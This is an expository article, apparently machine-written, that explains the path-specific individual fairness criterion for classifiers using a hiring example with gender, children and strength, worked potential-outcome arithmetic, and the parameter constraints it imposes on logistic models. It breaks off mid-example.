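# Path-specific individual-level fairness for classifiers: the zero conditional-mean unfair-effect criterion

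## Causal graphs, potential outcomes and unfair pathways

Path-specific individual-level fairness is a condition on classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as those who get a job offer and those who do not. It concerns a sensitive feature, an attribute such as gender or race whose influence on the decision is in question. That influence can follow several causal pathways, and people may object to some and accept others. Roughly, a classifier meets the condition if, among people with identical recorded features, switching the sensitive feature only along the objectionable pathways would leave the average decision unchanged. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021) stated the condition in this form in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, taking the definition from Wu, Zhang, Wu and Tong (2019).

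This section's vocabulary comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened had something been different. A single hiring example is enough to introduce it. Many people now apply for jobs through AI screeners, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* by Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

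### Hiring for a physically demanding job

Chikahara and colleagues use the example of an employer hiring for a job that requires physical strength. Each applicant's record has four features: gender A (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), qualification Q, number of children D and physical strength M. The decision Y is 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection.

Rejecting an applicant for being a woman is unfair because her gender by itself has no bearing on whether she can do the work. Courts have tested for this by asking whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different sex and "everything else had been the same", as in a 1996 ruling that Pearl (2001) quotes in *Direct and Indirect Effects*.

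Children are a less direct way to the same result. An employer who marks women down because they have children, or may have them, has not escaped the charge of discrimination by pointing to the children. The US Supreme Court held in 1971, in Phillips v. Martin Marietta, that refusing women with preschool-age children while hiring men for the same position violates the Civil Rights Act, as the case archive Oyez records. (That employer treated the same fact differently depending on the applicant's sex, so gender was also at work directly. Real cases rarely separate the routes as cleanly as the example does.)

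Strength is different, because if the job consists of lifting heavy things, an employer can reject people who cannot lift them and give men and women the same reason. More women than men will fail because gender affects strength, but that alone does not settle whether the failures are fair. In 2005 a federal court in Iowa ruled against a strength test at a meat-packing plant where workers lifted 35-pound rods of sausages to a height of about 65 inches. According to the EEOC's *Pre-Employment Test by Dial Corp. Discriminates Against Women* (2005), 97% of men passed, compared with fewer than 40% of women. Women had done the job for years with no more injuries than men, and the judge found the test harder than the job. The route through strength is therefore defensible only as far as M measures what the work requires, which the example assumes it does.

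Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of women as of men, regardless of the pathways through which gender affects its decisions. Suppose two employers each accept 60% of men and 30% of women. The first considers only whether applicants can lift the required load, and twice as large a share of the men can. The second offers desk work that every applicant could do, but rejects half of the women it would have accepted had they been men. Any rule based only on acceptance rates treats the two employers the same. Equalizing the rates would remove the second employer's discrimination, but would lead the first employer to reject much stronger men in favor of weaker women. Chikahara and colleagues object to such rules for this reason. An employer can also discriminate and still satisfy demographic parity. If its women applicants are better qualified, it could mark every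 one of them down for being a woman and end up accepting equal shares of women and men.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that criteria built on statistical relations cannot distinguish the ways a sensitive feature influences a decision. Their example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They consider this influence through department choice fair. The same problem arises in résumé screening. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, had eight language and vision-language models score about 60,800 résumés, then separated the influence through education and work experience from the influence through names and addresses. They found five patterns of discrimination that were not visible in the overall gaps.

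### The graph and its equations

A causal graph draws each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow, and the arrows never form a loop. In the hiring graph, arrows run from all four features to Y, because the classifier takes all four as input. Arrows also run from A and from Q to both D and M. Following the arrows from gender to the decision gives three pathways:

- A → Y, gender acting directly;
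- A → D → Y, gender acting through the number of children;
- A → M → Y, gender acting through strength.

D and M are mediators because gender affects them and they affect the decision. Q is not a mediator, since the graph has no arrow from A to Q. Leaving out that arrow is an assumption; in Pearl's hiring example, sex does affect qualification.

The unfair pathways, written π, are the first two in the list. Someone has to judge which pathways are unfair and specify them, because the graph does not contain that information.

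If A → Y were the only unfair pathway, the employer could remove it by withholding gender from the classifier. The pathway through D, the number of children, is harder to deal with. Chikahara and colleagues imagine a case where D depends only slightly on gender and mostly on things the employer has no record of, such as communication skills, which matter for the job. Dropping D would then lose useful information and remove almost no unfairness. It would be better to keep D and discount only the part of it that is due to gender, which has to be defined with equations.

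A structural equation model gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. The noise stands for everything about the person that affects the variable and does not appear in the graph. For the two mediators, Chikahara and colleagues use

D = A + U_D·Q

M = 3A + 0.5Q + U_M

where U_D and U_M are the noise terms. Nobody should read demography into these. The first equation gives every man exactly one more child than an otherwise identical woman, and their purpose is to be easy to compute with.

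An intervention on A replaces whatever equation determined A with a constant, A = 0 or A = 1, and leaves the other equations alone. It leaves the person's noise terms alone too, and this is what separates an intervention from a comparison between the women and the men in a data set, who differ in many ways besides gender. Setting A to a, where a is 0 or 1, gives

D(a) = a + U_D·Q

M(a) = 3a + 0.5Q + U_M

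D(1) is the number of children a person would have had as a man, and D(0) is the number they would have had as a woman. One is the value actually recorded for that person, and the other is a counterfactual attribute.

The remaining equation, for Y, is the classifier itself: Y = h_θ(A, Q, D, M), where θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. (A classifier that makes partly random decisions also has a noise term.) This equation describes a program's predictions, whereas in an ordinary causal study of hiring it would describe how managers reached the decisions on file. The managers' habits matter here only through what the classifier learned from them. Changing θ changes how unfair the model is, which makes it possible to train for fairness. The employer can also inspect the equation for Y line by line, while the equations for D and M are facts about the world that nobody has written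 down.

### The two potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the decision a person would receive under a stated setting of the sensitive feature. The definition needs two of them.

For the first, set A to 0 everywhere. The classifier then receives gender 0, the person's own qualification, and the children and strength that the person would have as a woman:

Y(0) = h_θ(0, Q, D(0), M(0))

For the second, set A to 1 along the unfair pathways only, and go through the inputs again. Gender enters directly along A → Y, which is unfair, so the first input becomes 1. Qualification does not depend on gender and stays as it is. The number of children lies on A → D → Y, also unfair, so D(0) becomes D(1). Strength lies on the fair pathway, so it keeps the value M(0):

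Y(1‖π) = h_θ(1, Q, D(1), M(0))

The unfair effect, for one person, is the difference Y(1‖π) − Y(0). With yes-or-no decisions it can only be 1, 0 or −1.

The second potential outcome describes an applicant with a man's gender and number of children but a woman's strength, a combination that no single setting of A produces. Pearl showed how to define such outcomes in 2001. A direct effect can be isolated by holding the mediators fixed and varying the cause, but there is no variable that can be held fixed to block a direct arrow while letting the indirect influence through. Pearl therefore switched off pathways instead of fixing variables. In each equation, the inputs that lie on the chosen pathways respond to the change, and the remaining inputs keep the values they would have had without it. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), then treated such effects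 as effects in a graph with some of its arrows turned off, and studied when they can be identified from data. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) uses the same device, with the cause at its "active" value on the pathways of interest and at a baseline value on all others.

The unfair effect holds strength at M(0), the person's own value at baseline. Pearl calls this kind of effect natural. Fixing one strength for everybody would be simpler, but it would measure what he calls a controlled effect, which can differ from the natural one. Suppose a classifier favours men only among very strong applicants. For a woman of modest strength, switching gender while keeping her own strength changes nothing, so she has no complaint. An effect appears if everyone's strength is fixed at a high level, but it doesn't apply to her because she doesn't have that strength.

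### One woman and one man

Take two applicants, both with Q = 2. The woman's noise terms are U_D = 0.5 and U_M = 1; the man's are U_D = 1 and U_M = 0. The equations give these attributes:

| Attribute | Woman (A = 0) | Man (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| D(0) | 1, observed | 2, counterfactual |
| D(1) | 2, counterfactual | 3, observed |
| M(0) | 2, observed | 1, counterfactual |
| M(1) | 5, counterfactual | 4, observed |

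Suppose a crude classifier adds qualification and strength, subtracts one point per child, adds two points for being a man, and makes an offer if the total is 4 or more.

For the woman, Y(0) uses her actual record, which gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 points and a rejection, the decision she would really get. For Y(1‖π), she gains two points for being a man and loses one for the extra child, which brings her to 4 points and an offer. Her unfair effect is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. The strength she would have had as a man, 5, is not used because the comparison leaves the fair pathway unchanged.

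For the man, Y(0) uses the counterfactual values of his number of children and his strength, which gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 point and a rejection. Y(1‖π) restores his gender and his three children but leaves strength at its counterfactual value, which gives 2 + 1 − 3 + 2 = 2 points and another rejection. His unfair effect is therefore 0. Yet his actual record scores 2 + 4 − 3 + 2 = 5 points, so the classifier makes him an offer. Neither potential outcome matches this decision because both leave out the extra strength that came with being a man, and without it he is rejected in both cases.

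This follows from taking A = 0 as the baseline, and Chikahara and colleagues note that one could equally start from A = 1 and switch the unfair pathways to 0. The choice of baseline can change a person's unfair effect even when the classifier stays the same. With the baseline at 1, both comparisons use a man's strength of 5 for the woman. She scores 7 points with A set to 1 everywhere and 6 with the unfair pathways switched to 0. She gets an offer both times, so her unfair effect is 0, whereas it was 1 with the baseline at 0. The man's unfair effect is 0 with either baseline.

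This arithmetic relied on knowing the equations and the noise terms, which no employer knows. For each applicant, an employer observes only one of D(0) and D(1), and only one of M(0) and M(1).

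## The definition, term by term

Since nobody can observe both D(0) and D(1) for the same applicant, the criterion concerns an average over people with the same record. A classifier meets it if

E[ Y(1‖π) − Y(0) | X = x ] = 0 for every x

Here X stands for all the features the classifier receives, which are (A, Q, D, M) in the hiring example. Lowercase x is one record, and E is the expected value. Chikahara and colleagues call the left-hand side the conditional mean unfair effect. Because decisions are 0 or 1, the criterion requires two probabilities of an offer to be equal among people with record x.

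### What the average covers

The woman from the previous section has Q = 2, one child and a strength of 2, and the points system rejected her. The classifier rejects every woman with that record, so Y(0) = 0 for all of them. Y(1‖π) depends on D(1), which is not in the record. Suppose 60% of these women would have had two children as men and 40% three. Those with two would score 4 points and get an offer, as she would, and those with three would score 3 and be rejected. The conditional mean unfair effect is 0.6, so the classifier fails the criterion at this record.

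The expectation averages over any noise that the record does not determine, and how much that is depends on the equations. In this example, the equation D = A + U_D·Q leaves none undetermined. A woman with Q = 2 and one child must have U_D = 0.5, so she and every other woman with her record would have had two children as men. The average therefore equals her own unfair effect. A 60–40 split needs a different equation for D, in which several noise values give women the same number of children but give men different numbers. Men's records can leave more noise undetermined than women's, because both D(0) and M(0) are counterfactual for a man. If the classifier makes partly random decisions, the expectation also averages over its random draws.

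The criterion conditions on A = 0 to select the people to average over, then sets A to 1 for them. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the source of the criterion, contrasts this with ordinary conditional effects, such as the effect of smoking on lung cancer at a given age. A person's age cannot contradict an intervention on smoking, but a recorded gender of 0 does contradict an intervention that sets gender to 1.

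The condition includes the number of children and the strength because they are evidence about the noise terms. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation in three steps: use the record to update the probabilities of the noise terms, replace the equation for A with a constant, and compute the other variables from the remaining equations. Conditioning on D = 1 means using the fact that the person has one child as evidence about her noise terms. The equations then give the number of children she would have had as a man, which need not be one.

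The unfair effect compares predictions for the same person under different genders, which differs from comparing a woman and a man whose records otherwise match. Suppose a classifier rejects anyone for whom D − A is 1 or more. It rejects a woman with one child but accepts a man with one child and the same Q and M, which looks like discrimination. But under D = A + U_D·Q, she would have had two children as a man, D − A would still have been 1, and the classifier would still have rejected her. Her unfair effect is 0, and so is his. Kusner and colleagues make this point with the equation X = A + U and a prediction proportional to U. Comparing different people who share the same X shows an effect of A, although no single person's prediction would change. The rejected woman could reasonably object that this defence depends entirely on an equation for D that nobody has verified.

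### Every record, and either baseline

Wu and colleagues define fairness for one given set of facts about a person. Chikahara and colleagues require it at every x, because unfair effects can differ in sign from one record to the next. Wu and colleagues found such differences in an artificial causal model, which they built so that they could compute the true effects. They assigned the model's equations at random, and the effects at four combinations of feature values were 0.15, −0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. Requiring an effect of exactly zero at every record is strict, and Wu and colleagues also define a relaxed version that allows effects up to a tolerance τ in either direction. At the tolerance of 0.1 used in their experiments, three of the four combinations pass.

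"Every x" can only mean every record that somebody could have, since an empty group has no average. A detailed record will often belong to only one applicant in the file, but the average is still meaningful because it is taken over all the people who might have produced that record, rather than over the actual applicants.

The choice of baseline changed the woman's unfair effect in the previous section, and it can also decide whether a classifier passes. If all pathways are unfair, switching the baseline from A = 0 to A = 1 only flips the sign of the effect. If there is a fair pathway, the switch also changes the strength at which the comparison is made from M(0) to M(1), so a classifier can pass with one baseline and fail with the other.

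Suppose everyone's strength would be between 0 and 3 as a woman and three points higher as a man. A classifier ignores data on children and accepts men with a strength of at least 1 and women with a strength of at least 2. It rejects a woman with a strength of 1.5 but would accept her as a man of the same strength, so her unfair effect is 1 with the baseline at 0. With the baseline at 1, both comparisons use her strength as a man, 4.5, which is above both thresholds, so her unfair effect is 0. The same is true of every other applicant, because everyone's strength as a man is at least 3. The classifier therefore satisfies the criterion with the baseline at 1, even though it rejects some women because they are women.

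The opposite failure is also possible. If the thresholds are 4 for men and 5 for women, nobody would reach either one with the strength they would have as a woman, so the classifier passes with A = 0 as the baseline. But it hires men with a strength of 4.5 whom it would have rejected as women of equal strength. No woman in this population reaches 4, so none has lost an offer because of the higher threshold. A = 0 is the better baseline for an employer worried about rejecting women, and an employer who cares about both cases can require both conditions.

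Kusner and colleagues describe a variant that avoids choosing a baseline. It holds features off the unfair pathways at the person's recorded values and switches the rest. In the hiring graph, the baseline is then A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men. The decision a person receives is therefore always one of the two being compared, which is not true for men under the criterion as Chikahara and colleagues state it.

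### From counterfactual fairness to a general formula

The main definition in Kusner and colleagues' paper has no fair pathways. Under it, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, given a person's record, the distribution of its predictions is the same under the person's actual value of A as under any other value. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the criterion with every pathway in π.

That is too strict for the hiring example. A classifier that accepts anyone with a strength of at least 3 and ignores everything else rejects the woman with a strength of 2. As a man, she would have had a strength of 5 and received an offer, so the classifier is counterfactually unfair to her. It still satisfies the path-specific criterion, because both potential outcomes use her strength of 2.

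Chiappa and Gillam narrowed the definition accordingly: a decision is fair toward an individual if it would have been the same in a world where the sensitive attribute differed along the unfair pathways. Kusner and colleagues had already proposed a similar variant in the supplement to their paper, also using Berkeley admissions as the example. Chiappa and Gillam's wording concerns one person's decision, but the path-specific effect they go on to define is an average difference, and the wording alone does not specify which people to average over.

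Wu and colleagues made that choice explicit. Their formula has two slots: a factual condition O = o, which states what is known about the people in question, and a set of pathways π. In the notation used here, the effect is

P(Y(1‖π) = 1 | O = o) − P(Y(0) = 1 | O = o)

and the classifier is fair for o if the effect is zero. They call this path-specific counterfactual fairness, and several older notions follow from particular choices of O and π:

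| Factual condition O | Pathways π | Resulting notion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | Total effect |
| Nothing, or A alone | A → Y | Direct discrimination |
| All features | A → Y | Individual direct discrimination |
| All features | All | Counterfactual fairness |
| All features | A → Y and A → D → Y | The criterion, in the hiring example |

*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) shows that a zero total effect, meaning that predictions have the same distribution under either setting of A, is equivalent to demographic parity when nothing in the graph causes A. Gender meets that condition here.

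Wu and colleagues do not include the last row in their list of earlier notions. They present "individual indirect discrimination" as new, with all features in O and only indirect pathways in π. They say nobody had studied it, probably because it is hard to define and identify. Their artificial test, however, combines the direct pathway with an indirect one, conditional on all features, and Chikahara and colleagues adopted that form of the criterion.

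### How the condition changes the meaning

The effect is an average over all applicants when O is empty, and over people with identical records when O contains every feature. An intermediate choice is to condition only on features that gender does not affect. In the hiring example, the only such feature is qualification, so the average includes all equally qualified applicants, whether they are women or men, strong or weak, with or without children.

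This intermediate version sometimes goes by the same name as the strict one. In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) define "path-specific individual fairness" with a formula that looks almost identical to the criterion, and they cite Wu and colleagues for it. But they condition on Z, which in their setup contains only the observed confounders; the sensitive attribute and the mediators are listed separately. The effect is easier to work with in this form because, in the case they treat, it needs no counterfactuals that mix two settings of A. This form is also a weaker condition, and the name does not fit it well because it applies to groups, such as equally qualified applicants, rather than to individuals. Schröder and colleagues describe their framework as one for group-level fairness.

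These conditions form an order, from strongest to weakest:

1. Y(1‖π) = Y(0) for everyone (with probability 1).
2. The mean unfair effect is zero given all features, for every x. This is the criterion.
3. The mean unfair effect is zero given qualification, for every value of Q.
4. The mean unfair effect is zero over the whole population.

Each implies the next. If everyone's two potential outcomes are equal, everyone's unfair effect is 0, and so is its average in any group. For the other steps, an average over a large group is a weighted average of the averages in the smaller groups that make it up. For the whole population,

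E[Y(1‖π) − Y(0)] = Σ P(X = x) · E[Y(1‖π) − Y(0) | X = x]

where the sum runs over all records x. If every term on the right is zero, the left-hand side is zero. The same argument within each level of qualification takes the criterion to the condition on Q.

The reverse implications fail. Suppose half the applicants have Q = 1 and half have Q = 2, and the classifier accepts only women with Q = 1 and men with Q = 2. Everyone with Q = 1 has an unfair effect of −1, because the classifier would accept them as women and reject them as men. Everyone with Q = 2 has an effect of +1. The population mean is zero, although the classifier decides every case by gender. It also satisfies demographic parity, since half the women and half the men receive offers. Chikahara and colleagues reject the population mean as a standard of individual fairness because large positive effects for some people can offset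 large negative effects for others.

Conditioning on qualification (Q) detects the unfairness in this classifier but misses it in a similar one. Suppose that at each level of Q, half the applicants would be strong if they were women, and the other half would be weak. A classifier that favours men among the strong and women among the weak by the same amount has a mean unfair effect of zero at every level of Q. It fails the criterion only when the condition also includes strength.

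### Can effects cancel among people with the same record?

If the classifier is deterministic, the criterion is nearly equivalent to requiring equal outcomes for everyone. The classifier computes Y(0) from a woman's record alone, so all women with the same record have the same Y(0). If Y(0) is 0, each of their unfair effects is 0 or 1. If Y(0) is 1, each is 0 or −1. In both cases, positive and negative effects cannot cancel, so the average is zero only if every woman's effect is zero.

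For men there is. Suppose a classifier ignores children and qualification. At a strength of 2 it accepts only men, and at a strength of 4 it accepts only women. Two men have identical records, but one would have had a strength of 2 as a woman and the other a strength of 4. This again needs a different equation from the earlier one, under which a man's record reveals M(0). The first man has an unfair effect of +1 and the second has −1. If men with this record divide evenly between the two types, their conditional mean is zero, and the classifier would appear fair judged on that record alone.

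However, it fails once the women's records are included, because women with a strength of 2 have an unfair effect of +1 that nothing offsets. It also fails in general if the noise terms are independent of gender and there are women at every level of qualification. Every type of man then has counterparts among the women with the same Q, D(0), D(1) and M(0), and therefore the same unfair effect. Because the criterion forces the women's effects to be zero, the men's must also be zero, except in cases with probability zero.

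*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) has a related lemma for the case where all pathways count. It states that a function's output is unchanged with certainty if and only if its distribution conditional on the function's inputs is unchanged. Chikahara and colleagues describe requiring equal outcomes for everyone as stricter than the criterion, and possibly too strict. Under the assumptions just given, it is stricter only for classifiers whose outputs are partly random.

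Many do, or at least produce a probability that an employer could use as one. Write c_θ for the probability of an offer that the classifier gives for stated features. Cancellation among people with the same record is now possible, even when the criterion holds at every record. For an example, let everyone have the same qualification. Everyone would have one child as a woman; as a man, half would have none and half would have two. Independently of that, half would have a strength of 1 as a woman and half a strength of 2, while everyone would have a strength of 5 as a man. The classifier uses these probabilities:

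| Features | c_θ |
|---|---|
| Woman, any record | 50% |
| Man, no children, strength 1 | 100% |
| Man, no children, strength 2 | 0% |
| Man, two children, strength 1 | 0% |
| Man, two children, strength 2 | 100% |

Two women each have one child and a strength of 1. Their records are identical, so each has a 50% chance of an offer. The first would have had no children as a man, and switching her gender and number of children to match would make an offer certain. The second would have had two, and the same kind of switch would make a rejection certain. Their expected unfair effects are +50 and −50 percentage points. Women with this record are split evenly between the two types, so the average effect is zero. It is also zero for women with a strength of 2, for whom the types are reversed. Among men with any given number of children, half would have had a strength of 1 as women and half a strength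 of 2, and their effects cancel in the same way. The classifier therefore meets the criterion at every record, even though the switch would change every applicant's chances.

No sensible employer would write such a table, and a trained model is unlikely to arrive at exactly these numbers. But the example shows that a classifier can meet the criterion without treating each person as it would have treated them otherwise.

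### Coin flips

A classifier that ignores every feature and flips a fair coin meets the criterion, because everyone's chance of an offer is 50% in both settings. Whether each person gets the same decision in both settings depends on whether the two potential outcomes share a coin flip. Chikahara and colleagues' formulas use the same random draw U_Y for both, so the outcomes always agree. If each potential outcome had its own independent flip, they would disagree half the time.

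In the third lottery, the employer draws a random number for each applicant and accepts women on even numbers and men on odd ones. Suppose two women with identical records draw a 3 and a 4. The woman with the 3 is rejected but would have received an offer as a man, an unfair effect of +1. The woman with the 4 receives an offer but would have been rejected as a man, an effect of −1. Every applicant would have had the opposite outcome as the other sex. All three lotteries give every applicant a 50% chance, so the criterion does not distinguish between them, even though the probability that a person's two outcomes differ is 0, one half or 1, depending on the lottery.

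Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version of counterfactual fairness that requires the two predictions to be equal with probability 1. They preferred the version based on distributions, partly because they thought it unclear whether adding independent randomness would itself be unfair. This preference seems right for lotteries, since a woman who had the same 50% chance as she would have had as a man has little to complain about, whatever the outcome. But the two women in the table of probabilities differ in a lasting way that changes their chances, and averaging over people is much harder to defend than averaging over random draws.

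### How individual is it?

Surveys usually class this family of definitions as individual-level. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, list counterfactual fairness among the individual-level notions. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) justifies this by noting that the formula contains the latent variable U, which stands for the noise terms. That reason is weak, because U is random in the formula and the probability averages over all its values that are compatible with the record. A definition that singles out one person has to fix the value of U. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) does so by conditioning on U = u, which leaves only the classifier's own randomness to average over.

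The criterion is individual-level in that unfair effects on people with different records cannot cancel out, which is an advance on any population average. It also guarantees equal outcomes for each person if the classifier is deterministic and the noise is independent of gender. For a randomized classifier, it does not guarantee this, and "record-level" would be a more accurate name.

"Individual fairness" has an older, different meaning in machine learning. Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their condition compares two actual people and requires someone to choose a measure of similarity, whereas the criterion requires a causal graph and compares a person with a counterfactual version of the same person. Neither condition implies the other. A strict cut-off at a strength of 3 meets the criterion, but it treats applicants with strengths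 of 2.9 and 3.1 differently, even though they would be similar under most measures. Conversely, a classifier can meet Dwork and colleagues' condition while rejecting every woman, if women and men are very dissimilar under the chosen measure.

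## What the criterion requires of a classifier's parameters

Suppose for now that the employer knows the structural equations. The criterion then becomes a set of equations in the parameters θ, and a classifier meets the criterion exactly when its parameters solve them.

### One equation for each record

Take a woman with the record (0, q, d, m). Her record already contains D(0) = d and M(0) = m, so her chance of an offer under Y(0) is c_θ(0, q, d, m). Under Y(1‖π) the classifier receives gender 1 and D(1) children, and everything else stays the same. The criterion sets the two chances equal on average:

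c_θ(0, q, d, m) = E[ c_θ(1, q, D(1), m) ]

The expectation runs over all women with her record. In the 60–40 example from the previous section, the equation is

c_θ(0, 2, 1, 2) = 0.6·c_θ(1, 2, 2, 2) + 0.4·c_θ(1, 2, 3, 2)

A man's record (1, q, d, m) contains D(1) and M(1), but both potential outcomes use M(0), and Y(0) also uses D(0). His equation therefore has an average on each side:

E[ c_θ(1, q, d, M(0)) ] = E[ c_θ(0, q, D(0), M(0)) ]

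For the man in the first worked example, the equation becomes c_θ(1, 2, 3, 1) = c_θ(0, 2, 2, 1). His actual strength of 4 does not appear in it.

Every possible record contributes one equation. With five levels of qualification, six possible numbers of children and ten levels of strength, there are 600 records and 600 equations. If an employer kept a table with one chance of an offer per record, the table would have 600 unknowns. Each equation would be linear in them, since it only adds up table entries with fixed weights. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses this linearity to show that, once the distributions are known, a single linear program finds the most useful table that satisfies a closely related definition. One solution to the 600 equations is the coin flip from the previous section, which gives everyone the same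 chance, and the important question is whether there are others.

Most classifiers are formulas rather than tables. A logistic classifier adds up a score and squeezes it into a probability:

c_θ(a, q, d, m) = σ(b + w_A·a + w_Q·q + w_D·d + w_M·m), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Here θ consists of the constant b and four weights, and these five numbers must satisfy all 600 equations. The equations are still linear in c_θ, but they are generally not linear in θ because σ is curved.

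### Only the direct pathway is unfair

If π contains only A → Y, the number of children stays at D(0) in both potential outcomes. The woman's equation loses its average and becomes

c_θ(0, q, d, m) = c_θ(1, q, d, m)

For a logistic classifier the two scores differ by w_A. Since σ is strictly increasing, the chances are equal only if w_A = 0. The men's equations then hold as well, and the other four parameters are free. This confirms that deleting gender from the inputs is enough to satisfy the criterion.

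A more flexible classifier, like the one with thresholds of 4 and 5 in the previous section, can satisfy the criterion and still use gender at strengths that no woman reaches. A logistic classifier can't do this, because it has a single gender weight for all strengths.

### Everyone's number of children shifts by the same amount

Now put A → D → Y back into π, and let D(1) = D(0) + α for every person. The woman's equation becomes

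σ(b + w_Q·q + w_D·d + w_M·m) = σ(b + w_A + w_Q·q + w_D·(d + α) + w_M·m)

and everything cancels except

w_A + α·w_D = 0

The men's equations give the same condition. The two scores differ by w_A + α·w_D at every strength M(0), so if this sum is positive, one side of the equation is larger at every strength and therefore on average.

With α = 1 and w_D = 0.8, w_A must be −0.8. Suppose the employer deletes gender instead, which sets w_A to 0. A woman with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of an offer. Switching the unfair pathways gives her one more child and a score of 0.8, which raises her chance to 69%. So the classifier fails by 19 percentage points although it never sees anyone's gender. To pass, it has to take 0.8 points off every man's score. (Whether an employer may lawfully do that is a separate problem.)

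When w_A = −α·w_D, the terms for A and D combine into w_D·(D − α·A), where D − α·A is D(0), the number of children the person would have had as a woman. The condition therefore lets the classifier give D(0) any weight, as long as it ignores the α extra children that result from being a man.

Chikahara and colleagues generated artificial data in which this case applies. Their equation for the number of children is D = A + ⌊0.5·Q·U_D⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so everyone would have one more child as a man. The simulated hiring managers make an offer with probability σ(−10 + 5A + Q + D + M). A classifier that copied them would have w_A + α·w_D = 5 + 1 = 6, so the switch would raise a woman's score from −3 to 3 and her chance of an offer from 5% to 95%. Changing the gender weight from 5 to −1 would remove the unfair effect while keeping every other feature.

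Dropping both A and D also satisfies the condition, since it sets both weights to zero, but it reduces accuracy more than keeping them with w_A = −w_D. In the paper's experiment with logistic classifiers on this data, an unconstrained classifier reached 87.8% accuracy and one without the two features reached 76.1%. Logistic classifiers without A and D are a special case of those with w_A = −w_D, so the best classifier under that condition fits the training data at least as well as the best one without the two features.

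Conditions of this kind date back to early work on causal fairness. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) consider a proxy P for the sensitive feature, such as a person's name, that also affects another feature X. If X contains a term β·P and the predictor is λ_P·P + λ_X·X, the proxy has no overall influence when λ_P + λ_X·β = 0. They also prove that leaving out the proxy is enough if it affects none of the features, which matches the case where only A → Y is unfair. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives a constraint of the same form for the sensitive feature itself, and warns that some non-linear models do not allow it.

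In a linear model with longer pathways, the unfair effect is the sum of the products of the coefficients along each unfair pathway. Chiappa and Gillam work through a model in which A affects M, M affects L, and all three affect Y. The unfair pathways are the direct one and those that start with A → M. The unfair effect is then θ_A→Y + θ_A→M·(θ_M→Y + θ_M→L·θ_L→Y), where each θ is the coefficient on one arrow.

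One way to meet the criterion is to set θ_A→Y to zero and choose θ_M→Y so that the terms in the inner bracket cancel. Chiappa and Gillam object that this cancels M out of the prediction altogether, including the information about the person that is unrelated to A. Using the weight on gender to cancel the unfair effect instead, as in w_A = −0.8, keeps that information.

A shift that depends on qualification can prevent a logistic classifier from using D. Suppose highly qualified people would have one more child as men and everyone else would have the same number. The conditions are then w_A + w_D = 0 and w_A = 0, so both weights must be zero. This limitation comes only from the classifier's formula. A classifier with an extra term for highly qualified men could subtract the additional child from their records only, and so satisfy the criterion while still using D.

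### The shift differs between people with the same record

The harder case is the 60–40 split, where the record does not determine the shift. Suppose that at every record, 60% of women would have had one more child as men and 40% two more. Take a logistic classifier with w_D = 1 and choose w_A = −1.396, which balances the equation for women with a score of 0:

| Woman's score | Chance of an offer | Average chance after the switch |
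|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 80.7% |

Women who differ only in strength have different scores, and no single w_A satisfies all of their equations. If the classifier uses strength and strength can take any value, the only exact solution is w_A = w_D = 0. This is because σ(s) behaves like e^s at very low scores and 1 − σ(s) behaves like e^(−s) at very high ones, so the equation can hold in both limits only if w_A + w_D and w_A + 2·w_D are both zero. The errors in the table are small, around one percentage point, but even at a score of 0, where the effects balance, the probability falls to 40.2% for some women and rises to 64.7% for others.

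One might hope that a more flexible classifier could do better. It usually can't. To see why, leave strength out of the classifier, consider only applicants with one level of qualification q, and assume that the noise is independent of gender and that both women and men have this qualification. The equations become

c_θ(0, q, d) = E[ c_θ(1, q, D(1)) | D(0) = d ] (women)

c_θ(1, q, d) = E[ c_θ(0, q, D(0)) | D(1) = d ] (men)

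Substituting the men's equation into the women's gives a condition on the women's chances c_θ(0, q, ·) that involves two random draws. The first draw is the number of children that a person with d children as a woman would have had as a man. The second is the number that people with that first number as men would have had as women. The average of c_θ(0, q, ·) over the second draw must equal c_θ(0, q, d).

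Among women with qualification q, some number of children gives the highest chance, say 70%. This 70% is an average of women's chances at the numbers the round trip can lead to. None of those chances is above 70%, so all of them must equal 70%. The same argument applies from each of those numbers. If repeated round trips connect every possible number of children, all women with qualification q have the same chance. Men's chances are averages of women's, so men with qualification q have that chance too. The classifier therefore can't use the number of children or gender to distinguish between people with the same qualification.

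A small example makes it possible to check this by hand. Let D be 1 for people with children and 0 for people without. Both values are equally likely for women and for men, and D(0) = D(1) for 75% of people, whichever value they start from. Write x₀ and x₁ for women's chances without and with children, and y₀ and y₁ for men's:

x₀ = 0.75·y₀ + 0.25·y₁ and x₁ = 0.25·y₀ + 0.75·y₁

y₀ = 0.75·x₀ + 0.25·x₁ and y₁ = 0.25·x₀ + 0.75·x₁

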